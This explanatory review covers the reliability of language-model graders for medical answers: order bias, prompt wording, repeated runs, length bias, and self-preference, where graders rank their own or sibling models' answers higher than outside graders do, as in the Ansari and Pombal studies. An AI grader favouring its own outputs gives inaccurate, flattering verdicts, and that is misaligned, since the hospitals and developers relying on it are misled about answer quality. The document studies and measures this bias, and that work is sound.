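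## How length, order, prompt wording and repeated runs change a verdict

A grader can also change its verdict when the medical content stays the same. Researchers look for this by changing something that should not matter and grading again. For the answer that allows black coffee until two hours before the anaesthetic but no milk, there are four simple tests:

- *Repetition:* run the same prompt again.
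- *Prompt wording:* rephrase the instructions, or add rules or examples, without changing the standard.
- *Order:* if the grader is comparing two answers, swap them.
- *Length and style:* pad the answer, or add headings and bullet points, without adding medical information.

None of these four tests requires a clinician, because if the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. All four are needed, because a grader can pass one and fail another. For example, a grader that always picks the first of two answers gives the same verdict on every run, but its verdict changes when the answers are swapped. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran two OpenAI graders 50 times per question on general tasks, separates random variation between runs from order bias and from sensitivity to the prompt.

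### Swapping two answers

The most detailed health study of these effects is the audit by Pakull and colleagues at University Hospital Essen. They tested six graders that a hospital can run on its own computers, because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. The graders were three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Mistral's Magistral Small, and Google's medgemma-27b, which has extra medical training. They marked four sets of German hospital texts that clinicians had already rated.

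| Texts | What the grader had to do |
|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Score seven qualities from 1 to 5 |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | Score eight qualities from 1 to 5 and answer two yes-or-no questions |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by Qwen3-235B | Choose the better summary on five qualities |
| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Find clinical errors |

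Most of these texts are written for hospital staff, so the exact percentages may not apply to answers for patients.

The researchers showed the graders each pair of discharge summaries in both orders. The share of choices that reversed after the swap ranged from 17% for the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering to 34% for medgemma. The graders tended to favour whichever summary came first. Medgemma agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. For gpt-oss-120b the figures were 50% and 48%, but it still reversed at least 17% of its choices, so comparing only its overall accuracy in the two orders would have missed most of the reversals.

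Pakull and colleagues also report that every grader favored the summaries written by a model, but part of their evidence does not support this. They count how often a grader switched to the model's summary after the order was swapped (32% of cases for medgemma) and how often it switched to the human one (2%). A grader that switches has chosen each summary once, so these counts measure its preference for a position, not for an author. For example, a grader that always picks the first summary will choose the human one when that comes first and the model's after the swap. Magistral's figures fit this reading. Its accuracy fell by 19 points after the swap, exactly the difference between its switches toward the model (24%) and toward the human (5%).

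The overall choices are better evidence. Experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of decisions and the model-written one in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. With worked examples in its prompt, gpt-oss-120b chose the human-written summary in 66.3% of decisions and the model-written one in 33.7%. Some of that difference may come from failing to identify the better summary, since a grader choosing at random would pick the model-written one half the time.

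Qwen3-235B wrote the model summaries and was also a grader. Pakull and colleagues argue that Qwen recognizing its own text can't be the main cause, because other graders switched toward those summaries more often than Qwen did. That argument relies on the same switches, so it is weak too.

gpt-oss-120b never called a tie. *The Coin Flip Judge?* describes a similar problem on general tasks, where graders often picked a winner even though their own average scores for the two answers hardly differed. Grading every pair in both orders and counting reversals as ties, as Pombal and colleagues did, is a simple protection, but it doubles the cost and does not make the grader any better at telling the answers apart.

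### Rewording the prompt

The first set-up for the Essen graders used a plain prompt containing the same questions the clinicians had answered. The second added the detailed rules from the clinicians' training to that prompt, and the third added worked examples instead. The fourth combined three graders by majority vote.

Detailed rules increased every grader's average error on the 1-to-5 scales. Worked examples reduced the error for three graders. The effects differed in the other formats, for example with the version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning.

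| Added to the plain prompt | Scoring from 1 to 5 | Choosing between two summaries | Finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | Less accurate | Accuracy down 7.0 points | Recall up 10.2 points |
| Worked examples | Slightly less accurate | Accuracy up 10.1 points | Recall down 14.8 points |

No prompt improved any grader's performance on all three formats. Results also varied between graders. The rules raised medgemma's error on the scales only slightly but lowered its recall by 9.8 points.

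Pakull and colleagues suggest that written rules override the meaning a model has already learned for a word like "thorough", while examples refine it. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and detailed guidelines clearly helped GPT-4o in the project that Genovese and colleagues describe. A developer therefore has to check a new prompt against clinicians' judgments in the format that will be used. Changing the prompt halfway through an evaluation of two models also makes their scores hard to compare.

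### Running the grader again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable word.

When Pakull and colleagues ran every grading three times, a model's repeatability in one format was a poor guide to its repeatability in another. On the 1-to-5 scales, Qwen3-235B without reasoning was one of the steadiest graders, with a standard deviation of 0.034 points between runs, compared with 0.286 for gpt-oss-120b with the plain prompt. When the task was to find errors, gpt-oss-120b had the lowest average disagreement between runs of the six, at 6.5%, and Qwen had the highest, at 10.3%.

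Other health studies report steadier graders. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) tested five graders on answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. Repeated runs of the same grader agreed with a mean kappa of 0.90. In *MedKIT*, a test of how well models use new findings about cancer treatment, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) ran seven graders five times on each of ten items. The median variance was zero in nearly every setting. The scores that varied were mostly on borderline answers, where a grader switched between two ratings.

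Ten items are too few to show that a grader is stable in general. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found graders much less stable on general writing tasks, with ratings almost arbitrary in the worst case. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully solve this, because the paper also found that forcing one fixed rating lowered agreement with people.

The way a developer runs a model also affects how consistent its results are. *The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 71 human experts and found that results varied more when the models were used through a company's online interface or processed many answers in a batch. A researcher who repeats a published evaluation with the same model and prompt may therefore get different scores.

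### Long answers

A longer answer has more room for warnings and conditions, so it may deserve its higher score. To measure length bias, researchers have to separate it from this real advantage.

Williams and colleagues compared five language models with clinicians. For each increase of one standard deviation in an answer's length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.20 for both the clinicians and GPT-5, 1.11 for MedGemma, 1.98 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, 2.57 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt had told all five models not to let length affect their ratings. All except GPT-5 were also more lenient than the clinicians about irrelevant content, where padding should lower an answer's rating.

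The Essen results show a similar pattern. On average, gpt-oss-120b rated the report summaries 1.31 points higher than the clinicians did for succinctness and 0.48 points lower for thoroughness. Pakull and colleagues note that this fits a preference for longer text.

Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues found that the models' scores were correlated with length and variety of vocabulary, while the experts' scores were not. They then shuffled the answers so that each was paired with the wrong question. Long answers kept their high scores, while short ones lost theirs. Better content can't explain this, because an answer to a different question should score badly however much it contains.

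Researchers altered a grader's internal representations, a technique called steering, and showed that wordiness was a major cause of the models' bias toward text written by AI. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

Formatting can also influence graders. On general tasks, *Judging the Judges* reports style bias between 0.10 and 0.76 before any correction. It warns that graders could disadvantage models trained on text with less markdown, the code that produces headings, bold type and bullet points.

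### Why MedKIT found no length effect

Thede and colleagues found no sign of length bias: an answer's length was no longer associated with its score once they accounted for whether the answer was correct. They give no figures for this test, so they could have missed a small effect, and their result does not necessarily conflict with the others.

The main difference is probably the grader's task. In the open-ended parts of MedKIT, the grader receives an answer along with the correct comparison of two treatments, for example that the drug combination FULV is inferior to IFL for colon cancer after surgery. It then rates from 1 to 5 how well the answer agrees with that comparison. An answer that recommends FULV over IFL is just as wrong in three paragraphs as in one sentence. A grader asked for a general opinion of an answer has no correct comparison to check it against, and may use length as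 a substitute for quality.

Because MedKIT controls for correctness, it tests only whether graders give extra credit for length itself. If 80% of long answers are correct but only 50% of short ones are, a grader that judges only correctness will still give long answers a higher average score. Controlling for correctness removes that difference. Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues used shuffled answers and found that some graders do give extra credit for length, at least when the answer does not fit the question.

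So length bias may be strong when a grader judges general quality and weak or absent when it checks one stated fact. Neither study tested this directly. A direct test would give the same grader long and short versions of the same answers, with and without a reference. MedKIT's result is weak evidence that ratings of qualities such as helpfulness or completeness are free of length bias, because a grader often has nothing so definite to check when rating them.

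### What changes when a grader replaces the experts

Pakull and colleagues replaced the expert panel with one grader for each format to see how these effects could change a hospital's decisions. They used gpt-oss-120b with worked examples for scores and choices, and Qwen3-235B with detailed rules for finding errors, because these set-ups had agreed well with the experts.

| Result | What it counts |
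|---|---|
| 57.2% of categories changed | Ratings of one text on one quality where the grader's category differed from the panel's |
| 41.7% of winners changed | Choices between two summaries on one quality where the grader's result differed from the panel's |
| 10.2% of errors missed | Sections with a major or critical error that the grader did not flag |

The 57.2% includes ratings that moved by only one point, such as from 4 to 5. Pakull and colleagues do not report how often a single clinician would have differed from the panel, so it is hard to judge how bad the figure is. The human benchmark for average error was 0.53 points on the report summaries and 0.82 on the nursing summaries, so clinicians would not have matched the panel perfectly either. Most graders did about as well as the benchmark on the nursing summaries.

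The direction of the changes is more worrying than their number. For the accuracy of report summaries, the share of ratings that were too high exceeded the share that were too low by 63.8 percentage points, whereas random errors would have made the two shares about equal. A hospital relying on this grader would judge its summaries to be more accurate than its own clinicians judged them. The bias also varied with the type of text. The grader overrated the usefulness of report summaries and underrated that of nursing summaries, so a correction based on one set would make the ratings of the other less accurate.

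The 41.7% corresponds to 73 of 175 decisions (35 pairs judged on five qualities). The experts had declared no winner in 14 of the 175, and because the grader never called a tie, all 14 count as changes. The grader picked the opposite winner in the remaining 59 changes, or about 34% of all decisions. With only 35 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 41.7% is wide, from 26.9% to 58.4%.

The share of choices that changed depended on the quality being judged, from 22.9% for which summary seemed human-written to 54.3% for clinical utility. Completeness was again difficult to judge. Across all graders and prompts, agreement with the experts on which summary was more complete (AC1) ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, below the experts' agreement with each other (0.51).

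Among the 710 sections, the best set-up missed 10.2% of those with a serious error and raised many false alarms. A section had a serious error if either of two oncologists had marked a major or critical error in it. The worst set-up, medgemma with detailed rules, missed 87% of these sections. A hospital could not assume that a different grader, or the same one with a different prompt, would miss only one in ten.

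Pakull and colleagues also warn that graders differed most from the experts on texts where the experts were unanimous. That finding is less secure because, as they acknowledge, the measure behind it is stricter when experts agree, and the average error on the 1-to-5 scales was slightly smaller for those texts.

### Why a repeatable grader can still be wrong

Running a grader several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors but doesn't correct errors the grader makes consistently. If a grader wrongly passes an unsafe answer in 30% of runs, the majority of nine runs will pass it only about 10% of the time. But if it wrongly passes the answer in 90% of runs, the majority will be wrong almost every time.

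A grader can give repeatable verdicts that still differ from those of experts. In Williams and colleagues' results, graders agreed with themselves at a kappa of 0.90 but with individual clinicians at only 0.22. The clinicians agreed with one another at just 0.32, so their judgments were an uncertain standard. In *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, three models gave public health messages stable ratings across sessions, but these were consistently higher than the experts' ratings. On general tasks, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found two graders with very repeatable verdicts but severe order bias.

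Some developers have to choose a grader before any clinician has labelled their answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to do this, using an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Five graders marked 1,200 of the coach's answers on seven qualities, and the researchers checked the graders for warning signs such as missing scores, favouritism, and rankings unlike those of two large commercial models. The coach's training data and the reference answers came from Claude and no expert had reviewed them, so the study tests only the screening method.

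The graders marked each answer once, so the study does not measure their overall repeatability. The one exception involved the three graders that the researchers ran themselves, at temperature zero. These graders failed to return 198 usable scores, and the same scores were missing again when the researchers reran those items.

A more serious fault appeared in 35 answers that had reached the length limit. Nearly all of them ran on into repeated, unrelated or invented text after the feedback. IBM's Granite-4.2-30B, which had the fewest missing scores of the three graders, gave these answers an average of 0.936 for correctness, against 0.935 for normal answers from the same versions of the coach. Its relevance scores hardly fell, though it did mark the answers down for not following instructions. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, a large commercial model, rated the cut-off answers slightly higher for completeness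 than the normal ones. Thirty-five answers are a small sample, but a developer without dental training can see that such text should lose marks.

Disagreement between the graders was harder to interpret. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented claims in 121 of the 400 answers from the two fully trained versions of the coach, and the other four graders flagged nothing in 39 of those 121. A majority vote would treat all 39 as false alarms, but they could equally be real errors that the other four graders missed. DeShong and colleagues plan to have dental hygiene experts review them.

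## How strongly graders favour their own health answers

A grader may be right to rank its own answer first. If GPT's answer to the coffee question warns against milk and Claude's does not, a clinician would prefer GPT's answer too. How often a grader picks its own answer therefore depends on both the quality of its answers and any bias towards them.

When a task has a known correct answer, researchers can tell whether a grader prefers its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) uses mathematics problems, among other tasks, where a grader that votes for its own wrong answer is clearly mistaken. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold judgments" as a stand-in for true quality, but these came from other language models. For health answers, clinicians' verdicts are the obvious choice of gold judgment.

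An easier method is to keep the answer fixed and change only the grader. If GPT ranks its coffee answer first and seven other models rank it fourth on average, the answer's quality can't explain the gap, because all eight graders read the same text.

### Eight models that answer and grade

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied this method to health answers. They used two models from each of four developers: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash from Google, and Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba. Each model wrote answers and graded the full set from all eight.

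The main part of Ansari and colleagues' study uses 620 questions that US physicians asked OpenEvidence in June 2026, such as "What size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass?" The questions come from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which physicians also compared four AI systems' answers to them. For Ansari and colleagues, each model answered every question once, in the role of the relevant specialist. Each grader then saw all eight answers to a question together, in random order and without the models' names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the eight from best to worst without ties. The ranking did not have to follow the scores.

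The researchers also simulated 200 consultations based on published teaching cases. Each of the eight models played the clinician, while Mistral Small 3.1, which was not being tested, played the patient. Each consultation had eight turns, four each for the clinician and the patient. The graders ranked the clinicians' performance after two, four, six and eight turns.

| Part of the study | Questions or cases | Gradings by eight models |
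|---|---|---|
| Physicians' questions | 620 | 4,960 |
| Consultations, at four lengths | 200 | 6,400 |
| Physicians' questions, ranked without a rubric | 100 | 800 |
| Physicians' questions, with the models' names shown | 200 | 1,600 |
| Total | | 13,760 |

Each model wrote only one answer per question and graded each set only once, so the study can't show how much the results vary between runs.

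### Three measures and a small example

For any answer, the *own grader* is the model that wrote it, and the *outside graders* are the others. The main measure is rank bias:

rank bias = average rank from the outside graders − rank from the own grader

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means that the own grader placed the answer closer to the top than the outside graders did. Score bias makes the same comparison with scores, using the average of the five qualities:

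score bias = score from the own grader − average score from the outside graders

Own-answer win rate uses only the grader's own ranking:

own-answer win rate = competing answers ranked below its own ÷ all competing answers

Suppose four models, A to D, answer the coffee question and rank the four answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks from grader A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
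| Ranks from grader B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ranks from grader C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ranks from grader D | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average from outside graders | 3.00 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| Rank bias of the own grader | +2.00 | +0.67 | +1.67 | +1.00 |
| Own-answer win rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Graders A, B and C each gave their own answer a win rate of 100%, but B's result is much better supported because the outside graders also ranked B's answer first. D ranked its own answer third, with a win in only one comparison out of three. Every other grader ranked that answer last, so D still placed it one position higher than they did.

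Score bias can be negative even when a grader ranks its own answer first. If A gives its own answer 4.0 out of 5 and the outside graders give it 4.4, 4.2 and 4.0, their average is 4.2 and A's score bias is −0.2. A may still rank that answer first if it is a strict grader and scored the other three answers even lower.

### Why the win rate misleads

On the physicians' questions, graders ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the outside graders did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). An answer can move at most seven places in a list of eight. This difference, the rank bias, was positive for all eight graders, and its average did not change after correcting for the order of the answers in the prompt. The first two columns of numbers in the table below are calculated from the rank biases and win rates that Ansari and colleagues report.

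| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from outside graders | Rank bias | Score bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
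| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, the highest rate of any grader. Most of that reflects the quality ranking it shares with the other graders, which also ranked Opus's answers highest, above about 86% of competing answers. Win rate alone therefore overstates how much Opus favours its own answers.

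The Qwen models' low win rates in their own rankings understate how much they favour their own answers. Qwen3.5-122B ranked its answers above only 30.2% of competitors, but the outside graders ranked them above only about 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself a lower win rate than Opus did, but its rank bias is far larger because the outside graders ranked its answers above less than half of the others.

Score bias is misleading for a different reason, because it mixes self-preference with leniency. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside graders did, yet ranked them first or second most of the time. It seems to be a strict grader that was less strict on its own answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash has the highest score bias, but some of that may come from scoring every answer generously.

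### How far to trust the rank bias

Rank bias also has weaknesses, and they affect the eight models differently.

Rank bias has a ceiling for models whose answers already rank near the top. The outside graders gave Opus an average rank of 2.0, so its rank bias could not have exceeded about 1.0, and it was 0.97. Opus might favour itself as strongly as Sol does without this being visible in the ranking. Ansari and colleagues argue that the bias depends on the grader and not on the quality of its answers, because the graders with the best answers are not consistently the most or least biased. The ceiling weakens that argument for the strongest model.

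Random error can look like self-preference when a model's answers rank near the bottom. A grader that ranked at random would give every answer an average rank of 4.5. The outside graders put Qwen3.8-27B's answers at 7.0, so a more erratic grader would tend to rank them higher, whoever wrote them. Random error may therefore account for all of Qwen3.8-27B's rank bias of 0.32. It cannot explain the results for the two GPT models. Random error would have worsened the rank of Terra's answers from 3.7 towards 4.5, but Terra ranked them at 1.4.

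Outside graders also move their own answers up, which pushes other answers down, so even an impartial grader would appear to favour itself slightly. Across the eight models, the average rank of an answer would be 4.5 if no grader favoured any model. Graders ranked their own answers 3.43 on average, and outside graders ranked those same answers 4.65, a gap of 1.22 places. About 1.07 places of that gap come from graders promoting their own answers, and the other 0.15 from outside graders pushing those answers down.

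These corrections leave the average effect and the GPT results mostly unchanged. However, they make it less certain that every grader favours itself, because the weakest model may not.

### Rubrics, names and specialties

Graders might favour their own answers because those answers suit the five qualities in the rubric. To test this, Ansari and colleagues had the graders rank answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality, with no criteria. The average rank bias was 1.26 places, almost the same as before. Only Qwen3.8-27B no longer had a clear bias. Its rank bias was 0.16 places, with an interval that included zero.

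The graders' rankings with and without the rubric matched on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time and on the best answer 87.1% of the time. The order of all eight answers was identical only 16.1% of the time, so the rubric mainly affected answers that were close in quality.

Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design does not effectively control self-preference. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they tested one broad rubric and told the graders that the ranking need not follow it. A list of specific criteria restricts a grader much more, and the next section covers whether it reduces self-preference.

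Showing the graders which model had written each answer slightly reduced their bias towards their own answers, from an average of 1.24 rank places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. The fall is too large to be chance, but it removes only about 8% of the bias, and Opus was the only individual grader with a clear change after correction for multiple tests. Hiding the names therefore does very little to prevent the bias. The graders must be responding mostly to something in the text of the answers, such as style, formatting or the way an answer argues its case.

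If the text matters more than the name, graders should also favour answers by their siblings, the other models from the same developer. Graders ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than graders from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each grader's ranking of its own answer, so it does not measure the preference for siblings separately. But favouring their own answers cannot explain the whole effect, because the average would have been only about 0.6 places if graders had been neutral about their siblings. Combining the 1.27 with the 1.22 from the main analysis suggests that graders ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher than graders from other developers did, and their siblings' answers about 1.2 places higher. These are averages over four families, and the effect could be quite different in any one of them.

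The medical subject made no clear difference to how strongly graders favoured their own answers. Average rank bias ranged from 0.91 places for radiology questions to 1.54 for family medicine, but shuffling the specialty labels at random often produced differences just as large. The differences between graders were more than four times as wide as those between specialties.

### Consultations and longer answers

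In the simulated consultations, self-preference was about half as strong.

| Turns shown to the grader | Rank bias | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.53 to 0.69 |

The small differences between the four lengths could be due to chance (p = 0.17). Among individual graders, Sol's rank bias rose from 0.77 places at two turns to 1.20 at eight, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 1.05 to 0.65.

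The consultations are a second example of how win rates can mislead about self-favouring. Qwen3.5-122B had the best consultations of the eight models after two turns and the worst after eight, and its own-answer win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. It still favoured itself, ranking its own consultations higher than the outside graders did by 0.62 places at two turns and 0.41 at eight. Over the same turns, Opus's win rate rose from 51.6% to 88.4%, mostly because its consultations improved relative to the others.

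Taken together, the graders rated longer answers higher. On the physicians' questions, an answer twice as long as another ranked 1.31 places higher and scored 0.59 points more, after accounting for the question, the grader, the author and the order of the answers. In the consultations, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.66 to 3.00 places. Some of this advantage may be because the longer answers were better.

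Length can cause rank bias only if some graders reward it more than others, because otherwise the grader that wrote an answer and the outside graders would reward its length equally. Williams and colleagues, in their study of questions from Rwandan health workers, found that length raised the odds of a higher rating far more with some graders than with others. A grader that rewards length more than the others do, and also writes long answers, would rank its own answers above where the others put them. It would also favour any other long answer, so its rank bias would overstate how much it favours answers because they are its own.

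On the physicians' questions, graders showed less self-preference for their longer answers, and doubling the length went with a drop of 0.54 places in rank bias. In the consultations they showed more, with a rise of 0.24 to 0.33 places per doubling. The ceiling on rank bias might account for the drop, since long answers already rank high and have less room to rise, but then the consultations should have shown a drop too. The length results therefore do not settle how much the ceiling matters. Ansari and colleagues conclude only that length does not explain self-preference in both tasks.

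### Self-preference on one-word answers

MedQADE, the German test with a missing word in each sentence, gives a second set of figures, based on right-or-wrong verdicts. Five of its nine graders had also answered the questions. Philipp and colleagues counted each verdict as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. For each of those five graders, they took its verdicts on its own answers and subtracted the average verdict that other developers' graders gave the same answers.

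Four of the five graders passed their own answers more often than the outside graders did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Gemma 3 4B, which also agreed least with physicians. Qwen3-4B passed its own answers 4.4 points less often than the outside graders did. Graders often favoured other models from their own family too, but not always. Compared with the outside graders, Gemma 3 4B passed the answers of the larger Gemma 3 27B 11.5 points more often and GPT-5.4 Mini passed those of GPT-5 Nano 6.6 points more often, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded Gemini 2.5 Flash more harshly.

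One-word answers leave almost no room for style or length, so gaps this large are surprising. But the measure does not subtract a grader's general leniency, which could produce the same gap without any self-preference. Subtracting the grader's gap on other developers' answers from its gap on its own answers would rule this out. The ranks in Ansari and colleagues' study avoid the problem, since a grader cannot rank all eight answers first.

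A grader may also pass its own wrong answers without favouring itself, because it repeats the same mistake when grading. A model that has learned the wrong hormone for lowering blood sugar will write that hormone in the gap and may well accept it in any model's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how often this happens by repeating four earlier experiments on self-preference, mostly on general tasks. Whenever a grader's own answer was the worse of two, they replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured how likely the grader was to choose the replacement.

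Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this comparison. For example, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries of CNN news stories an average of 49% of its vote, about 18 percentage points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries, so the 49% doesn't show favouritism. The remaining self-preference was more common in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers on a general knowledge test 62% of its vote, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

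Most of those graders were older open models, so the 10.4% should not be applied to GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. The same method would work well on MedQADE because physicians have already labelled nearly all of its 19,000 answers. A researcher could check whether Gemma 3 4B passes its own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers to the same question. Until someone does, the 16.3 points may be partly self-preference and partly the errors of a weak grader.

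*MedEvalArena* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker effects. Six models from different developers wrote medical exam questions and then judged whether one another's questions were valid. The estimated advantage that graders gave to questions from their own model family ranged from 0 to 11 percentage points, and no estimate was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The upper end is similar to the MedQADE figures, so these results are not good evidence that the effect is absent. Judging whether an exam question is valid is also a different task from grading advice.

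### Could the own grader be right?

Ansari et al. and Philipp et al. both measured self-preference against outside graders rather than physicians, and those graders can share the same errors.

Suppose Sol is the only one of the eight models that has information about a dangerous interaction between two drugs, and only its answer warns about it. As a grader, Sol uses that information and ranks its own answer first. The outside graders lack that information, so they treat the warning as clutter and rank the answer fifth. Sol's rank bias is then +4, even though a pharmacist would agree with Sol's ranking. This is plausible because a model uses the same medical knowledge to write an answer and to grade it. Wherever a model has more knowledge than the others, an accurate verdict on its own answer will look like self-preference.

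Ansari and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their physician review is unfinished. Their rankings therefore show that graders place their own answers higher than other models do, but not how much of the 1.22 places is error.

Some of this self-preference must be mistaken, because the graders contradict one another. The win rates imply that Opus ranked its own answer first on at least 95% of the physicians' questions and Terra on at least 55%, so both ranked their own answers first on at least half the questions. On each of those questions, at least one grader was wrong unless the two answers were equally good. This conclusion doesn't depend on physicians' judgments, but it doesn't show which grader was wrong.

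Feng and colleagues partly checked this with physicians, using the same questions but mostly earlier models. They had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence, each judging questions from their own specialty. The three general-purpose models then graded the same pairs. The physicians rated GPT-5.5's answers lowest on all five qualities, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility.

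The researchers compared each grader's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Averaged over the five qualities, tau was −0.20 for GPT-5.5, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the one case where physicians had judged the answers, GPT-5.5, the grader with the marked self-preference, also agreed with them least. This makes it less likely that the large rank biases of the newer GPT models come mainly from superior knowledge.

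However, the physicians are an imperfect standard. Pairs of physicians who compared the same answers often disagreed, with a weighted kappa between 0.09 and 0.38 depending on the quality being rated. Physicians also tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. When its answer was longer, they rated it about level with its rivals for accuracy, so some of GPT-5.5's low rating may reflect brevity. Only 1.2% of the physicians contacted completed the survey. OpenEvidence, whose product ranked first, ran the survey and paid the participants. This conflict of interest matters more for OpenEvidence's own result than for the order of the three general-purpose models.

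Directly testing whether GPT-5.6 Sol is right to favour its own answers would require physicians to rank the answers that Ansari and colleagues' graders have already ranked. Sol ranked its own answers 1.7 on average, while the outside graders ranked them 4.7. If the physicians' average were near 1.7, Sol's self-preference, the largest in the study, would mostly reflect good judgment.

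## Self-preference under yes-or-no criteria, and its causes

Splitting a judgment into yes-or-no criteria should reduce self-preference. When a grader picks the better of two coffee answers, one of them its own, tone or layout can sway the choice. If it only has to decide whether one answer warns against milk, it has no second answer to compare, no scale to interpret and no need to decide how much the warning counts. The broad rubric that Ansari and colleagues tried did not reduce self-preference, but it still left the ranking of whole answers to the graders.

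Pombal, who works at the health technology company Sword Health, and colleagues tested whether narrow criteria do better. Twelve models both wrote answers and graded them: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two versions of Meta's Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick), three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

### Counting wrong passes

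Pombal and colleagues count how often a grader gives an answer credit it has not earned. For a positive criterion, this means passing an answer that fails it. For a negative criterion, it means overlooking a fault. They then compare the grader's own answers with those of unrelated models, meaning models from other families:

ratio = share of its own failures that the grader passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

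A grader that passes 40% of its own failures and 40% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1, which means it is lenient but does not favour itself. The MedQADE figures in the previous section lack this correction.

For example, GPT-5's code for programming problems failed 337 tests. When grading the same code, GPT-5 judged that it would pass 128 of them, or 38.0%. When grading the ten unrelated models' code, it wrongly passed an average of 1.88% of failures. The ratio is 38.0 ÷ 1.88, or about 20.

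### Tasks that a program can check

Two of the three tests have objective answers. One contains 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The other contains 177 programming problems with 5,685 test cases, each of which became a yes-or-no criterion. A program determined the correct verdicts, so a grader was wrong whenever it passed its own output on a criterion that the output failed.

| Grader | Ratio on instructions | Ratio on code | Ratio on HealthBench |
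|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
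| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

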